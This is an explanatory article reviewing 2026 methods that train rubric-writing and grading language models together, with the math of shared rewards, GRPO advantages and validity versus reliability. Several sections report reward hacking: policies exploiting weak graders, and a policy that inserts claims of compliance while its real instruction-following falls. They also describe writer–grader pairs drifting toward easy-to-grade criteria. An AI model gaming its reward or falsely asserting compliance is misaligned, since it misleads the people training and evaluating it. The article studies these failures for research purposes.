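# Co-adaptation and collusion between jointly trained criteria writers and graders

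## Criteria writers, graders and the reward they share

Some methods for training language models split evaluation between two models. A *writer* reads a task and produces a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for judging answers to that task. A *grader* then scores the answers against the rubric. Papers also call the writer a "rubric generator" or "rubricator", and the grader a "judge" or "verifier". The scores are used to train a third model, the *policy*, whose answers people will eventually read.

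Since early 2026, several groups have trained the criteria writer and the grader together and rewarded both for the same result. This lets the writer learn which criteria its grader can use, but the pair may drift towards criteria that are easy to apply, which may not be the ones that identify good answers. Nearly all the direct evidence dates from 2026, and much of it comes from studies in which the grader was not being trained.

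### Why open-ended tasks get rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and an update makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an answer key or a test suite. There is no answer key for a short story or an answer to a medical question, and the quality of either depends on several things at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning.

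An older solution is a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to give each answer a single number. The number works as a training signal but doesn't show why one answer beat another, whereas a rubric puts the reasons in words. In the scheme that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, each criterion carries a weight, the grader marks it as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A criterion can also name a fault, and the answer then earns the weight by avoiding it. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVOLM* that separating the writer from the grader also lets a small grader score reliably against concrete criteria that it could not have derived on its own. People can also inspect the criteria, and a developer can pair the writer with a different grader later.

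A bad rubric can make a grader less accurate than no rubric, though. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, sampled five rubrics for each test example, had GPT-5 rate them, and kept 300 examples that had at least one good rubric and one bad one. A grader built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good rubric and 49.3% with a bad one. Part of the gap between good and bad rubrics comes from how they were selected, since GPT-5's ratings took into account whether a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Still, the drop from 61.0% to 49.3% means that the grader followed bad criteria and misjudged some answers it would otherwise have judged correctly.

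### One prompt, from rubric to reward

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) work through an example from their system, Rubric-ARM. The user opens the prompt with a sentence about armed conflict and the suffering it causes. The user then asks whether a thumb war, a game in which two players try to pin each other's thumbs, is violent, and mentions caring about both physical and psychological violence.

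The writer receives only the prompt and produces six criteria. Two are "hard rules", which require the response to directly address whether a thumb war counts as violence and to consider physical and psychological aspects. The other four are "principles", softer standards such as clear definitions, logical support and a respectful tone.

Next the grader receives the prompt, the rubric and two answers. Answer A is about armed conflict, and answer B calls a thumb war a fun and harmless pastime. The grader finds that A breaks the rule about addressing thumb wars and that B satisfies both hard rules, so its verdict is B. The dataset stores the answers as a *preference pair*, meaning two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. The label here is also B, so the reward is 1. If the verdict and label had differed, the reward would have been 0.

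Write $o$ for the verdict and $o^\star$ for the label. Training adjusts the writer's parameters $\theta_r$ and the grader's parameters $\theta_j$ towards the same goal:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[o=o^\star]\big]$$

The grader is also rewarded for following the required output format, but both models share the correctness term. Two rival graders that worked without a rubric did badly on the thumb-war pair. One became confused and gave no decision, and the other chose A. Xu and colleagues selected this case to make a point, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often rubrics correct a verdict.

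The correctness reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label, not on why it matches. If the writer had produced the rule "the response must stay under 100 words" and B happened to be the only response short enough, the grader would have chosen B and both models would have received the same reward of 1.

Rubric-ARM's grader compares the two answers side by side. The grader in a related system, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), scores each answer alone. The writer receives a reward when the preferred answer gets the higher score, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

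### How the reward changes a model

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For one prompt, the model in training produces a group of outputs, and each output $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

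Xu and colleagues train their writer with a group size of six rubrics per prompt. If four of the six lead the grader to the correct verdict, the rewards have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Each successful rubric then gets an advantage of about +0.71, and each failure gets about −1.41.

If all six succeed, every advantage is zero and the writer gets no training signal from the prompt. The same thing happens to a policy when a rubric gives all its answers the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "advantage collapse". Even a sensible criterion therefore provides no training signal if every answer already meets it. This is why the *discriminative reward* is popular. The writer receives it when its rubric makes the grader separate two answers, usually in a given order.

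### Validity, reliability and what "easy" means

Whether a criterion helps depends on its *validity* and its *reliability*. Validity is how often the criterion, applied correctly, favours the better answer. Reliability is how often the grader applies it correctly.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) includes a case in which two systems' rules were equally valid but their grading differed in reliability. The prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Answer A contains 16 and answer B contains 13, and the expert label favours A. Rubric-ARM and the paper's own system, ReVeR, wrote practically the same rule. ReVeR's grader counted with a one-line program and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's grader, which can only read the answers, chose B in all three repeats, whichever answer came first.

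Whether a criterion is easy depends on the grader. A language model that cannot run code fails at counting letters, even though the check looks very simple. An *easy criterion* is therefore one that the grader at hand applies with high reliability. It need not be a yes-or-no rule. When Liu and Wang later trained their writer against a fixed grader, the criteria moved away from binary rules and towards generic principles. Anyone who equated easy criteria with mechanical checks would have misread that change.

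### Co-adaptation, collusion and gaming a fixed grader

*Co-adaptation* means that a model does better with its training partner than with an equally able partner it never trained with. This can be harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfies only one part. A writer could learn to split such criteria in two. Its rubrics would still check the same things, and its grader would make fewer mistakes. The pair would have co-adapted, because the benefit would disappear with a grader that never had the weakness.

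*Collusion* means that the pair raises its shared reward in a way that does not track quality. Relying on the rule about 100 words would qualify if short answers won more often in the training data for reasons unrelated to their merit. The word does not imply intent. GRPO makes rewarded outputs more likely, so the pair can come to rely on answer length without either model representing its partner. The studies of Rubric-ARM and related methods do not test the much stronger claim that two models deliberately conspire to mislead the people training them.

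Papers use "co-adaptation" loosely. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) warns that a writer and a policy with shared parameters could "co-adapt", inflating rubric scores without improving actual quality. That is collusion in the sense above, though between a writer and a policy. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term approvingly for a writer and a policy that keep pace with each other.

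A policy can also game a grader that never changes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on pre-made rubrics with a fixed grader and had three stronger models re-check the grader's decisions. On medical questions with the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, they examined criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. All three checkers rejected 39% of those credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. These rejected credits are failures of reliability, but there was also a failure of validity. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges who used no rubric preferred the untrained one.

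Liu and Wang found a cruder exploit in a policy they trained on rewards from Rubric-ARM, whose writer and grader had been trained together and then frozen. After training, 56 of the policy's 541 answers to an instruction-following test included an explicit claim to comply with the instructions, compared with 1 before training. Actual compliance on the strictest measure fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

An *anchor* is a source of feedback that the jointly trained models cannot change, such as human labels or a *frozen* checker, which is not updated during that training. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* uses verified task outcomes as its anchor, giving the writer a high reward when its rubric ranks several attempts in the same order as their verified results. Other anchors are weaker. Li and colleagues' EvoLM has a frozen grader but no human labels. One of its three ways to build a preference pair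 is to match the policy's current answer with one from an earlier stage of training and treat the newer answer as better. The standard for a better answer therefore changes with the policy, even though the grader is fixed.

### Which models learn in which system

Two of the systems have nearly the same name. Ding and colleagues developed EvoRubrics, while Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) presented EvoRubric in *EVORUBRIC*. Chen and colleagues developed RACE.

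| System | What learns | Grader | What the writer's reward rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues | Writer and grader, in turns | Learns | Preference labels |
| Rubric-ARROW, Jiang and colleagues | Writer and grader, in turns | Learns | Preference labels |
| C2, Kawabata and Sugawara | Writer and grader, from one prepared set of rubrics | Learns | Preference labels, via a fixed base model |
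| EvoLM, Li and colleagues | Writer and policy, as one model | Frozen | Pairs built from the policy's own answers |
| EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues | Writer and policy, as one model | Frozen | A frozen criterion checker, spread of scores, agreement among rubrics |
| EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues | Writer and policy, as two add-ons to one base model | Frozen | Mainly spread of scores and pre-made rubrics |
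| RACE, Chen and colleagues | Writer and policy, as one model | Frozen | The order that an earlier rubric gave two answers |
| ReVeR, final stage, Liu and Wang | Writer only | Frozen | Preference labels |

When the grader is frozen, only the writer can adapt. It can learn which criteria the grader handles well and write more of them, so EvoLM, RACE and the others can reveal a drift towards easy criteria, but not a convention that requires both models to change. For example, a grader that is still learning might come to treat "vivid language" as a cue for length, while the writer learns to include that phrase wherever longer answers tend to win. Only Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW could develop such a convention. Both use *alternating training*, which updates one model while the other is frozen and then swaps them, so the convention would have to build up over several rounds.

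C2 is hard to classify because both of its models learn, but neither responds to the other's updates. They learn instead from rubrics that a fixed base model has already sorted into helpful and misleading. C2's writer also reads both answers before it drafts the rubric, so it could in principle choose a winner first and write criteria that favor it. The writers in Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW see only the prompt, so they cannot pass along a verdict in this way.

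The choice of evaluator also limits the evidence. Ding and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both the grader in training and the judge in the final tests, so a quirk of that model could raise both the training reward and the test score. Guan and colleagues used an evaluator from a different model family, which makes a shared quirk less likely.

When a writer and a grader both learn from a shared reward, does the share of easy criteria in the rubrics grow, and does the validity of the criteria fall as it grows? A larger share of easy criteria would not by itself show that validity had fallen. Li and colleagues report that their trained writer puts expected intermediate results into the criteria, so that a very small grader can check an answer by matching, and such criteria may be both easier and more valid. Better agreement with the preference labels would not show that validity had held up,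 because a pair can gain agreement through reliability while losing validity. Answering the question requires measuring reliability and validity separately, using a source that took no part in the training to measure validity.

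## How alternating training of writer and grader works

Rubric-ARM, by Xu and colleagues, and the later Rubric-ARROW, by Jiang and colleagues, train the writer and the grader in turns. Rubric-ARROW, which shares several authors with Rubric-ARM, keeps the same schedule but changes how the grader scores answers. In both systems, the writer and the grader start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B, so updating one does not change the other's parameters. Policy training starts only once the writer and grader are finished and can supply the rewards.

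### The warm-up

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that a model already produces some of the time, so both models first learn by imitation. In Rubric-ARM, the writer learns to reproduce synthetic rubrics, and the grader learns to reproduce worked judgments. According to Liu and Wang, the rubrics came from a stronger "teacher" model that was given a preferred and a rejected answer and proposed criteria to distinguish them. The writer learned to predict those criteria from the prompt alone. So even before reinforcement learning begins, the rubrics lean towards whatever separates two answers.

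Rubric-ARM also instructs its grader to pick one "gatekeeper" criterion that it can verify without opinion, such as a word limit or a required format. Criteria like creativity or clear writing cannot be gatekeepers. This gives mechanical rules priority by design, so finding that they decide many verdicts after training would not show that training had caused it.

### Two phases, one objective

Write $\pi_r$ for the writer and $\pi_j$ for the grader. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the writer draws a rubric $r$ and the grader draws a verdict $o$. With both draws written out, the shared goal of matching the preference label $o^\star$ is:

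$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,o^\star)}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_j(\cdot\mid x,y_1,y_2,r)}\big[\mathbb{1}[o=o^\star]\big]$$

Xu and colleagues update one model at a time, because if both changed at once, each would be training against a moving target. They split the preference data into equal, non-overlapping parts and use one part in each of three rounds. Each round updates the grader first.

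In the grader phase, the frozen writer produces one rubric for each preference pair, and the training code caches it for reuse. This saves computation and gives the grader stable criteria to learn from. The grader produces seven judgments per pair, with the answers in random order, and each judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. To earn the format reward as well, a judgment must comment on every criterion, then give an overall justification and a decision. This format makes the grader go through the whole rubric, but a judgment can follow it and still base its verdict on something else.

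Training then freezes the updated grader and switches to the writer, which produces six rubrics for each prompt. The grader gives one verdict under each rubric, always choosing the most likely next word, and the rubric receives a reward of 1 or 0. The writer gets no additional reward for covering the whole request or for choosing criteria that a person would choose.

### The rubric as a latent variable

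Xu and colleagues compare this schedule to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden quantities. Suppose a researcher has the heights of people from two groups but doesn't know who belongs to which group. EM alternates between estimating each person's likely group (the E-step) and re-estimating each group's average height (the M-step).

In Rubric-ARM, the rubric is a hidden, or *latent*, variable because the data include which answer won but not the criteria behind the choice. The writer phase resembles the E-step because it raises the probability of rubrics that lead the current grader to predict the winning answer. The grader phase resembles the M-step because it improves the grader's predictions given those rubrics.

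The analogy to EM is loose in two ways. An exact E-step would infer the rubric from the answers and the label, whereas the writer receives only the prompt. Textbook EM also never worsens the fit to the data from one step to the next, but noisy GRPO updates can.

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates hidden values that explain the data, but these values may not correspond to anything real. If it is set to fit two groups, it will divide a list of heights into two even if everyone came from the same population. Similarly, a rubric can fit the labels without describing what made the better answers better.

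### The gradient-variance theorem

Training estimates the gradient, the direction of improvement, from random samples. If these estimates have high variance, meaning they scatter widely, learning becomes unstable. Xu and colleagues prove a theorem that compares the variance in the two phases.

Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the grader reaches the correct verdict under rubric $r$. Let $u_j$ be the direction in parameter space that makes the grader's correct verdict more likely, and $u_r$ the direction that makes the writer's sampled rubric more likely. In the grader phase, with a cached rubric $\bar r$, the only randomness is whether the verdict comes out right:

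$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_A\mid\bar r)=p(\bar r)\,(1-p(\bar r))\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The writer phase has a second source of randomness, because the rubric itself varies:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_B)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The theorem states that the writer's variance exceeds the grader's average variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_B)>\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_A\mid\bar r)]$. It requires an assumption about the relative size of the two gradients:

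$$\frac{\lVert u_r\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert}>\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+C_1\,p}}$$

$C_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the variation among the rubrics the writer tries. If $p$ is 0.7 and $C_1$ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.68, so the result still holds if the writer's gradient is about a third shorter than the grader's. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because both models produce text of similar length from the same vocabulary. They don't report gradient measurements.

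The inequality is also less surprising than it looks, because only the writer's side includes variation between rubrics; the grader's side holds the rubric fixed. The derivation uses the raw reward of 0 or 1, without GRPO's step of subtracting the group average.

The theorem gives a reason to train the grader first, on the less noisy signal, but it does not compare alternating updates with simultaneous ones. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), therefore overstates the theorem when it describes alternating updates as "proven" to reduce variance compared with joint optimization.

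The theorem is about the stability of learning and doesn't show whether criteria are valid. The quantity $p(r)$ measures agreement with the label, regardless of what produces it. If the rule about staying under 100 words always led the grader to the labelled answer, $p(r)$ would be 1, the verdict would add no noise, and the rule would be an ideal rubric by this measure.

### What Rubric-ARM's scores show

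Xu and colleagues tested the trained writer and grader on ten sets of preference pairs. They mainly compared them with Rubric-RM, an earlier system whose writer and grader learned separately, by imitation only. They also ran Rubric-ARM with the writer updated first and without the format reward. *Precise IF*, the test set where scores changed most, is the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark about following exact instructions. All figures are percentages, and "five votes" means a majority vote over five judgments.

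| System | Average | Average, five votes | Precise IF | Precise IF, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 73.0 | 34.4 | 40.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Rubric-ARM, writer first | 72.4 | 74.9 | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, no format reward | 72.6 | 75.5 | 25.6 | 43.8 |

Rubric-ARM's gain of 4.7 points over Rubric-RM is substantial but uneven. It is 9.6 points on FollowBench and only 0.5 on IFBench, although both test instruction following. Rubric-ARM also adds both reinforcement learning and joint training. Xu and colleagues did not train the grader alone with reinforcement learning while keeping the writer fixed after the warm-up, so it is unknown how much of the gain required continuing to train the writer.

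Some of Rubric-ARM's improvement probably didn't come from better criteria. Changing the order of the two answers moved its accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM. Xu and colleagues attribute this greater reliability to randomly ordering the answers during grader training.

Updating the writer first lowers the average score by 2.4 points, and Precise IF alone accounts for about 1.8 of them. Across the other nine test sets the average loss is 0.8 points, and on four of them the reversed order does slightly or clearly better. Taking five votes brings the Precise IF score back up from 24.4 to 39.4. The writer has no randomness at test time, so the five votes most likely use the same rubric, and voting mainly removes the grader's random errors. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from inconsistent grading rather than worse criteria. The same pattern appears without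 the format reward.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger grader gives the writer a less noisy signal. The signal may also be less biased, since a weak grader can reward a poor criterion it applies well over a good one it misapplies. Reversing the training order also changes which model is updated last, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of starting with a stronger grader.

Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM outside its training domain on WritingPreferenceBench, where a grader chooses between pieces of creative and practical writing. None of the models compared had trained on the benchmark. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%, Rubric-RM 60.3% and the best of the other open models 59.8%. Rubric-ARM gained most on functional writing, from 58.3% to 67.8%, and nothing on scripts or role-play. The result is evidence that the writer and grader had not merely memorized their training topics.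 But they were still working together, so any habits they had developed for each other carried over to the new prompts.

### Outside checks on Rubric-ARM

Liu and Wang, who both worked on Rubric-ARM, later compared its rubrics with ones that experts had written from the prompts alone. This comes closer to a test of validity than anything in the original paper, because the experts took no part in the training. An automatic matcher decided which generated criteria meant the same as an expert's. On chat prompts, 24.2% of Rubric-ARM's criteria matched an expert criterion, compared with 20.3% for Rubric-RM. But Rubric-ARM's rubrics covered less of what the experts had asked for (25.3% compared with 28.9%). On instruction-following prompts, Rubric-ARM again had a larger share of matching criteria (31.9% compared with 26.4%) and lower coverage (41.0% compared with 43.8%).

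Shorter rubrics alone could produce this pattern. Xu and colleagues note that Rubric-RM tends to write longer lists, and in one of their examples it wrote twelve criteria while Rubric-ARM wrote eight. The comparison shows no sign that joint training filled the rubrics with irrelevant criteria, though the jointly trained rubrics left out more of what the experts wanted. Matching an expert is also only a proxy for validity, since a criterion that no expert listed might still favour the better answer.

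On the same benchmark, Rubric-ARM's advantage in choosing answers mostly disappears. It picked the preferred answer about as often as random guessing would, 49.6% of the time on chat prompts and 50.4% on instruction-following prompts, compared with 47.7% and 53.7% for Rubric-RM.

In one of Liu and Wang's examples, the rubric itself fails. The user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Experts preferred the answer that asked for the missing details. Rubric-ARM's writer produced a hard rule requiring the response to multiply the "annual amount" by the number of years, although the prompt mentions no annual amount, and a principle about presenting the final number clearly. The grader found that neither answer did the multiplication and chose the one experts had not preferred because it at least gave a number, though that number was wrong even on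 the answer's own assumptions. The grader made the same choice in all three repeats, whichever answer came first.

The two papers report different results from training a policy on Rubric-ARM's reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and its strictest score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. When Liu and Wang trained the same model, its score on that measure fell and it began asserting its own compliance. They used a different mix of prompts and trained each policy once, so the difference may come from the training setup or from chance.

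Liu and Wang ran the same experiment with the separately trained Rubric-RM. That policy's average score across their benchmarks rose from 53.9 before training to 55.1, while the average for the policy trained on Rubric-ARM fell to 51.8. On a second instruction-following test, 228 of 1,200 answers from the Rubric-ARM policy contained a statement of compliance, compared with 47 for Rubric-RM and 14 for the untrained policy. The Rubric-ARM policy gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to open-ended prompts, but the gain was 2.5 points when the score was corrected for style.

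In this experiment, the pair that was more accurate on most preference tests gave the reward that was easier to exploit when the policy could keep adjusting to it. When Liu and Wang used the two systems only to pick better and worse answers in advance for the policy to learn from, both policies improved by similar amounts.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment close to pairing each writer with a new grader. They trained policies with several methods' rubrics, using the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the frozen grader for all of them. Rubric-ARM's policy averaged 70.8 on eight benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for their own method, RACE, and 71.3 for EvoLM. Yet Rubric-ARM scored highest of the three on RewardBench 2, with 56.1 compared with 49.2 and 46.0. This could mean that Rubric-ARM's writer works less well without its own grader. It could equally mean, as Chen and colleagues conclude, that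 how well rubrics help choose between fixed answers is a poor guide to how well they train a policy. They don't report the same policy experiment with Rubric-ARM's own grader, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### Scoring by probability margins

Rubric-ARROW scores each answer alone, which suits policy training because every answer needs its own score. But pass-or-fail marks produce many ties, since two answers often pass the same criteria.

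Jiang and colleagues break the ties by using the grader's confidence. When the grader is about to mark criterion $k$, it assigns one probability to "true" and another to "false". The criterion's score is the difference, and the answer's score is a weighted average:

$$d_k=p_k^{\text{true}}-p_k^{\text{false}},\qquad s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,d_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A hard rule has a weight of 3 and a principle has a weight of 1. Suppose a rubric has one of each and two answers pass both, so pass-or-fail marks would give them the same score. If the grader gives "true" a probability of 0.9 on the hard rule and 0.6 on the principle for the first answer, the margins are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is 0.65. If the probabilities for the second answer are 0.7 and 0.8, the margins are 0.4 and 0.6 and the score is 0.45.

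The score therefore favors criteria that are easy for the grader to judge, even before the writer has learned anything about the grader. A criterion on which the grader is split 0.55 to 0.45 contributes a margin of only 0.1, however important the criterion is.

To test whether the margins carry information, Jiang and colleagues replaced them with random probabilities. On InfoBench, the real margins resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly and the random ones 63. On IFBench, they resolved 68 and 67 of 115, so the grader's confidence broke ties no better than chance there. The real margins did preserve far more of the decisions that were already correct, 234 of 255 on IFBench compared with 130 for the random ones. But random numbers would be expected to scramble correct decisions, so this difference is only weak evidence that the margins are informative.

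### Different rewards for the two phases

In the warm-up for Rubric-ARROW, GPT-5-mini marks each answer against existing synthetic rubrics. Jiang and colleagues keep only the pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. The reinforcement learning that follows uses only preference labels, again in three rounds on separate parts of the data.

A preference label marks which answer is better, but not what score either should get. In the grader phase, the grader therefore scores each answer several times under a cached rubric, and each score is compared with the other answer's average. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. Suppose the preferred answer gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 (average 0.43), and the rejected answer gets 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 (average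 0.30). The preferred answer's 0.6 and 0.5 each earn 1, but its 0.2 earns nothing because it is below 0.30. The rejected answer's scores are all below 0.43, so each earns 1.

Two theorems support this reward. Under symmetric random noise, a score falls on the right side of the other answer's average more than half the time exactly when the preferred answer has the higher expected score. And if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ for both answers, and their expected scores differ by $\Delta$, the probability of landing on the right side after $n$ scores per answer is

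$$J_n=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, this gives 76% for one score per answer and 82% for six. As in Rubric-ARM, what the theorems guarantee is a better signal for reproducing the label.

In the writer phase, the frozen grader scores both answers under each new rubric. In Jiang and colleagues' appendix, the writer's reward, with its penalty for long or repetitive rubrics, takes a simple form:

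$$R=\begin{cases}1.1 & \text{correct order, and the shortest such rubric in the group}\\ 1 & \text{correct order}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The "penalty" is a small bonus for the rubric with the fewest criteria, and it does not measure redundancy. To keep rubrics from shrinking without limit, the bonus applies only when the successful rubrics in the group average at least five criteria.

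A bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If four of six rubrics succeed and one gets the bonus, its advantage is about 0.79 and the other successful rubrics get 0.68. If all six succeed, only the bonus separates them, so the shortest rubric gets an advantage of about 2.24 and the other five get −0.45. On prompts the pair has already mastered, training therefore rewards only brevity, even if a longer rubric covers the request better. Removing the length term lowered average accuracy from 73.1 to 72.3, so the term seems to help overall.

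### Convergence within a phase

Jiang and colleagues also prove a limited form of convergence. For whichever model is learning, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, down to a floor set by the group size, clipping and slightly outdated samples. When the gradient is small, further small changes to that model would barely improve its reward, but the model may not have found the best solution.

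The proof assumes that one model stays fixed while the other trains. When the roles swap, the newly trained model changes the objective, so the guarantee applies to each phase separately. The theorem doesn't rule out the pair cycling from one round to the next or settling on a private convention. If such a convention reproduced the labels well, each phase could converge to it in turn.

### Results for Rubric-ARROW, and an untested partnership

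Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1 on the same ten test sets that Xu and colleagues used, while its own warm-up version averaged 69.3. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, but it again lacks a version in which only one of the two models went through reinforcement learning. RIFL, the strongest competing method that scores answers one at a time, scored 71.7. Rubric-ARM's 74.8 is higher than all of these, but its grader compares two answers directly, which is an easier task.

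Jiang and colleagues also tested how well each system picks the best of several answers on 100 prompts, using a stronger model and the benchmark's rubrics as the reference. Rubric-RM's picks got worse once it had more than eight answers to choose from, while Rubric-ARROW's kept improving. Because the reference rubrics did not come from Rubric-ARROW's writer, this is modest evidence that the pair's scores reflect more than its own criteria. In policy training with GRPO, Rubric-ARROW raised the average benchmark score from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.6 for the warm-up version.

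All of these tests evaluate the writer and grader together. Neither paper, including its appendices, tests the trained writer's rubrics with an equally able outside grader, or the trained grader with another writer's rubrics. Neither measures how often the criteria favour the better answer when applied correctly. The published scores could therefore reflect better criteria, a more careful grader, or habits that work only within the pair.

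An example that Jiang and colleagues present as a success shows why the distinction matters. The prompt asks for the difference between birding and bird watching. The good answer describes birding as more active and committed, and the bad one claims that people do birding with their eyes and bird watching with their ears. Rubric-ARROW's first criterion requires the response to "directly address" the question. The bad answer does so, but the grader failed it for not explaining the difference accurately, and passed the good answer.

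Both answers failed the other two criteria, so the correct verdict depended on the grader reading "directly address" in the first criterion as "answer correctly". A grader that read the phrase literally would have passed both answers on that criterion, giving them identical marks overall. RIFL's grader did apply a similar criterion literally, one about directly comparing the two activities, and passed the bad answer. The Rubric-ARROW example is a single selected case, so it can't show whether the grader learned its stricter reading from training with this writer.

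## Why the shared reward can favour easy criteria

The reward in Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW doesn't separate better criteria from better grading. The writer can earn a high reward either with a criterion that identifies better answers or with one that its grader rarely gets wrong.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a rubric has one criterion, the label always marks the better answer, and a grader that misapplies the criterion picks the wrong one of the two answers by that criterion. Write $v$ for validity and $q$ for reliability. The verdict is correct if the criterion favours the better answer and the grader applies it properly. It is also correct if the criterion favours the worse answer and the grader's mistake cancels this out. If mistakes are equally common in both cases, the chance of a correct verdict is

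$$P = vq + (1-v)(1-q)$$

A prompt might ask for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. A deep criterion, such as "a ten-year-old could follow this", might favour the better answer 90% of the time, but a small grader might apply it correctly only 60% of the time. A surface criterion, such as "the sentences are short", might favour the better answer only 70% of the time, but the same grader might apply it correctly 98% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration.

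$$P_{\text{deep}} = 0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4 = 0.58$$

$$P_{\text{surface}} = 0.7\times0.98+0.3\times0.02 = 0.692$$

A writer trained against this grader gets more reward from the surface criterion. If a large GRPO group contains equal numbers of both kinds of rubric, the surface rubrics have an average advantage of about +0.12 and the deep ones about −0.12. These advantages are small compared with the noise in single verdicts, but they have the same signs on every prompt of this kind, so surface rubrics gradually become more common.

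The formula is easier to read after some rearranging:

$$2P-1 = (2v-1)(2q-1)$$

Each factor is 0 at chance and 1 at perfection. Validity and reliability affect $P$ symmetrically, so a criterion with $v=0.9$ and $q=0.7$ has the same $P$ of 0.66 as one with $v=0.7$ and $q=0.9$. For the deep criterion above, one extra percentage point of reliability adds 0.8 points to $P$, while one extra point of validity adds only 0.2. The deep criterion has a higher $P$ than the surface one once the grader applies it correctly more than 74% of the time.

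The formula also gives 0.66 when the rule favours the worse answer 70% of the time and the grader applies it in reverse 90% of the time. The verdicts would be as good as before, but the rubric would mislead anyone else who used it.

EvoLM's reward for its writer is similar, although its grader is frozen. The reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the gap between the two answers' scores and 0.3 to correct formatting. With one pass-or-fail criterion and the assumptions above, the expected gap is $(2v-1)(2q-1)$. Li and colleagues also conclude that their own objective "favors concrete, verifiable criteria over abstract ones".

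### The same product in test theory

Classical test theory, the statistics behind exams and aptitude tests, contains the same result under the name *attenuation*. A test with random errors predicts an outcome less well than an error-free version would:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent gradings of the same answers. When the better answer is equally likely to be in either position, the correctly applied criterion has a correlation of $2v-1$ with the label. Reliability is $(2q-1)^2$, and its square root is $2q-1$. So the deep criterion has a true correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the grader's errors reduce it to 0.16.

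*Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* credits the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen with discovering in 1945 that greater reliability can lower a test's validity. Jane Loevinger named this the "attenuation paradox" in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* quotes Gulliksen's explanation that the variance of a test, which rises with its reliability, is greatest when half the people score zero and the other half get everything right. Such a test is very consistent, but it can't rank people within either half.

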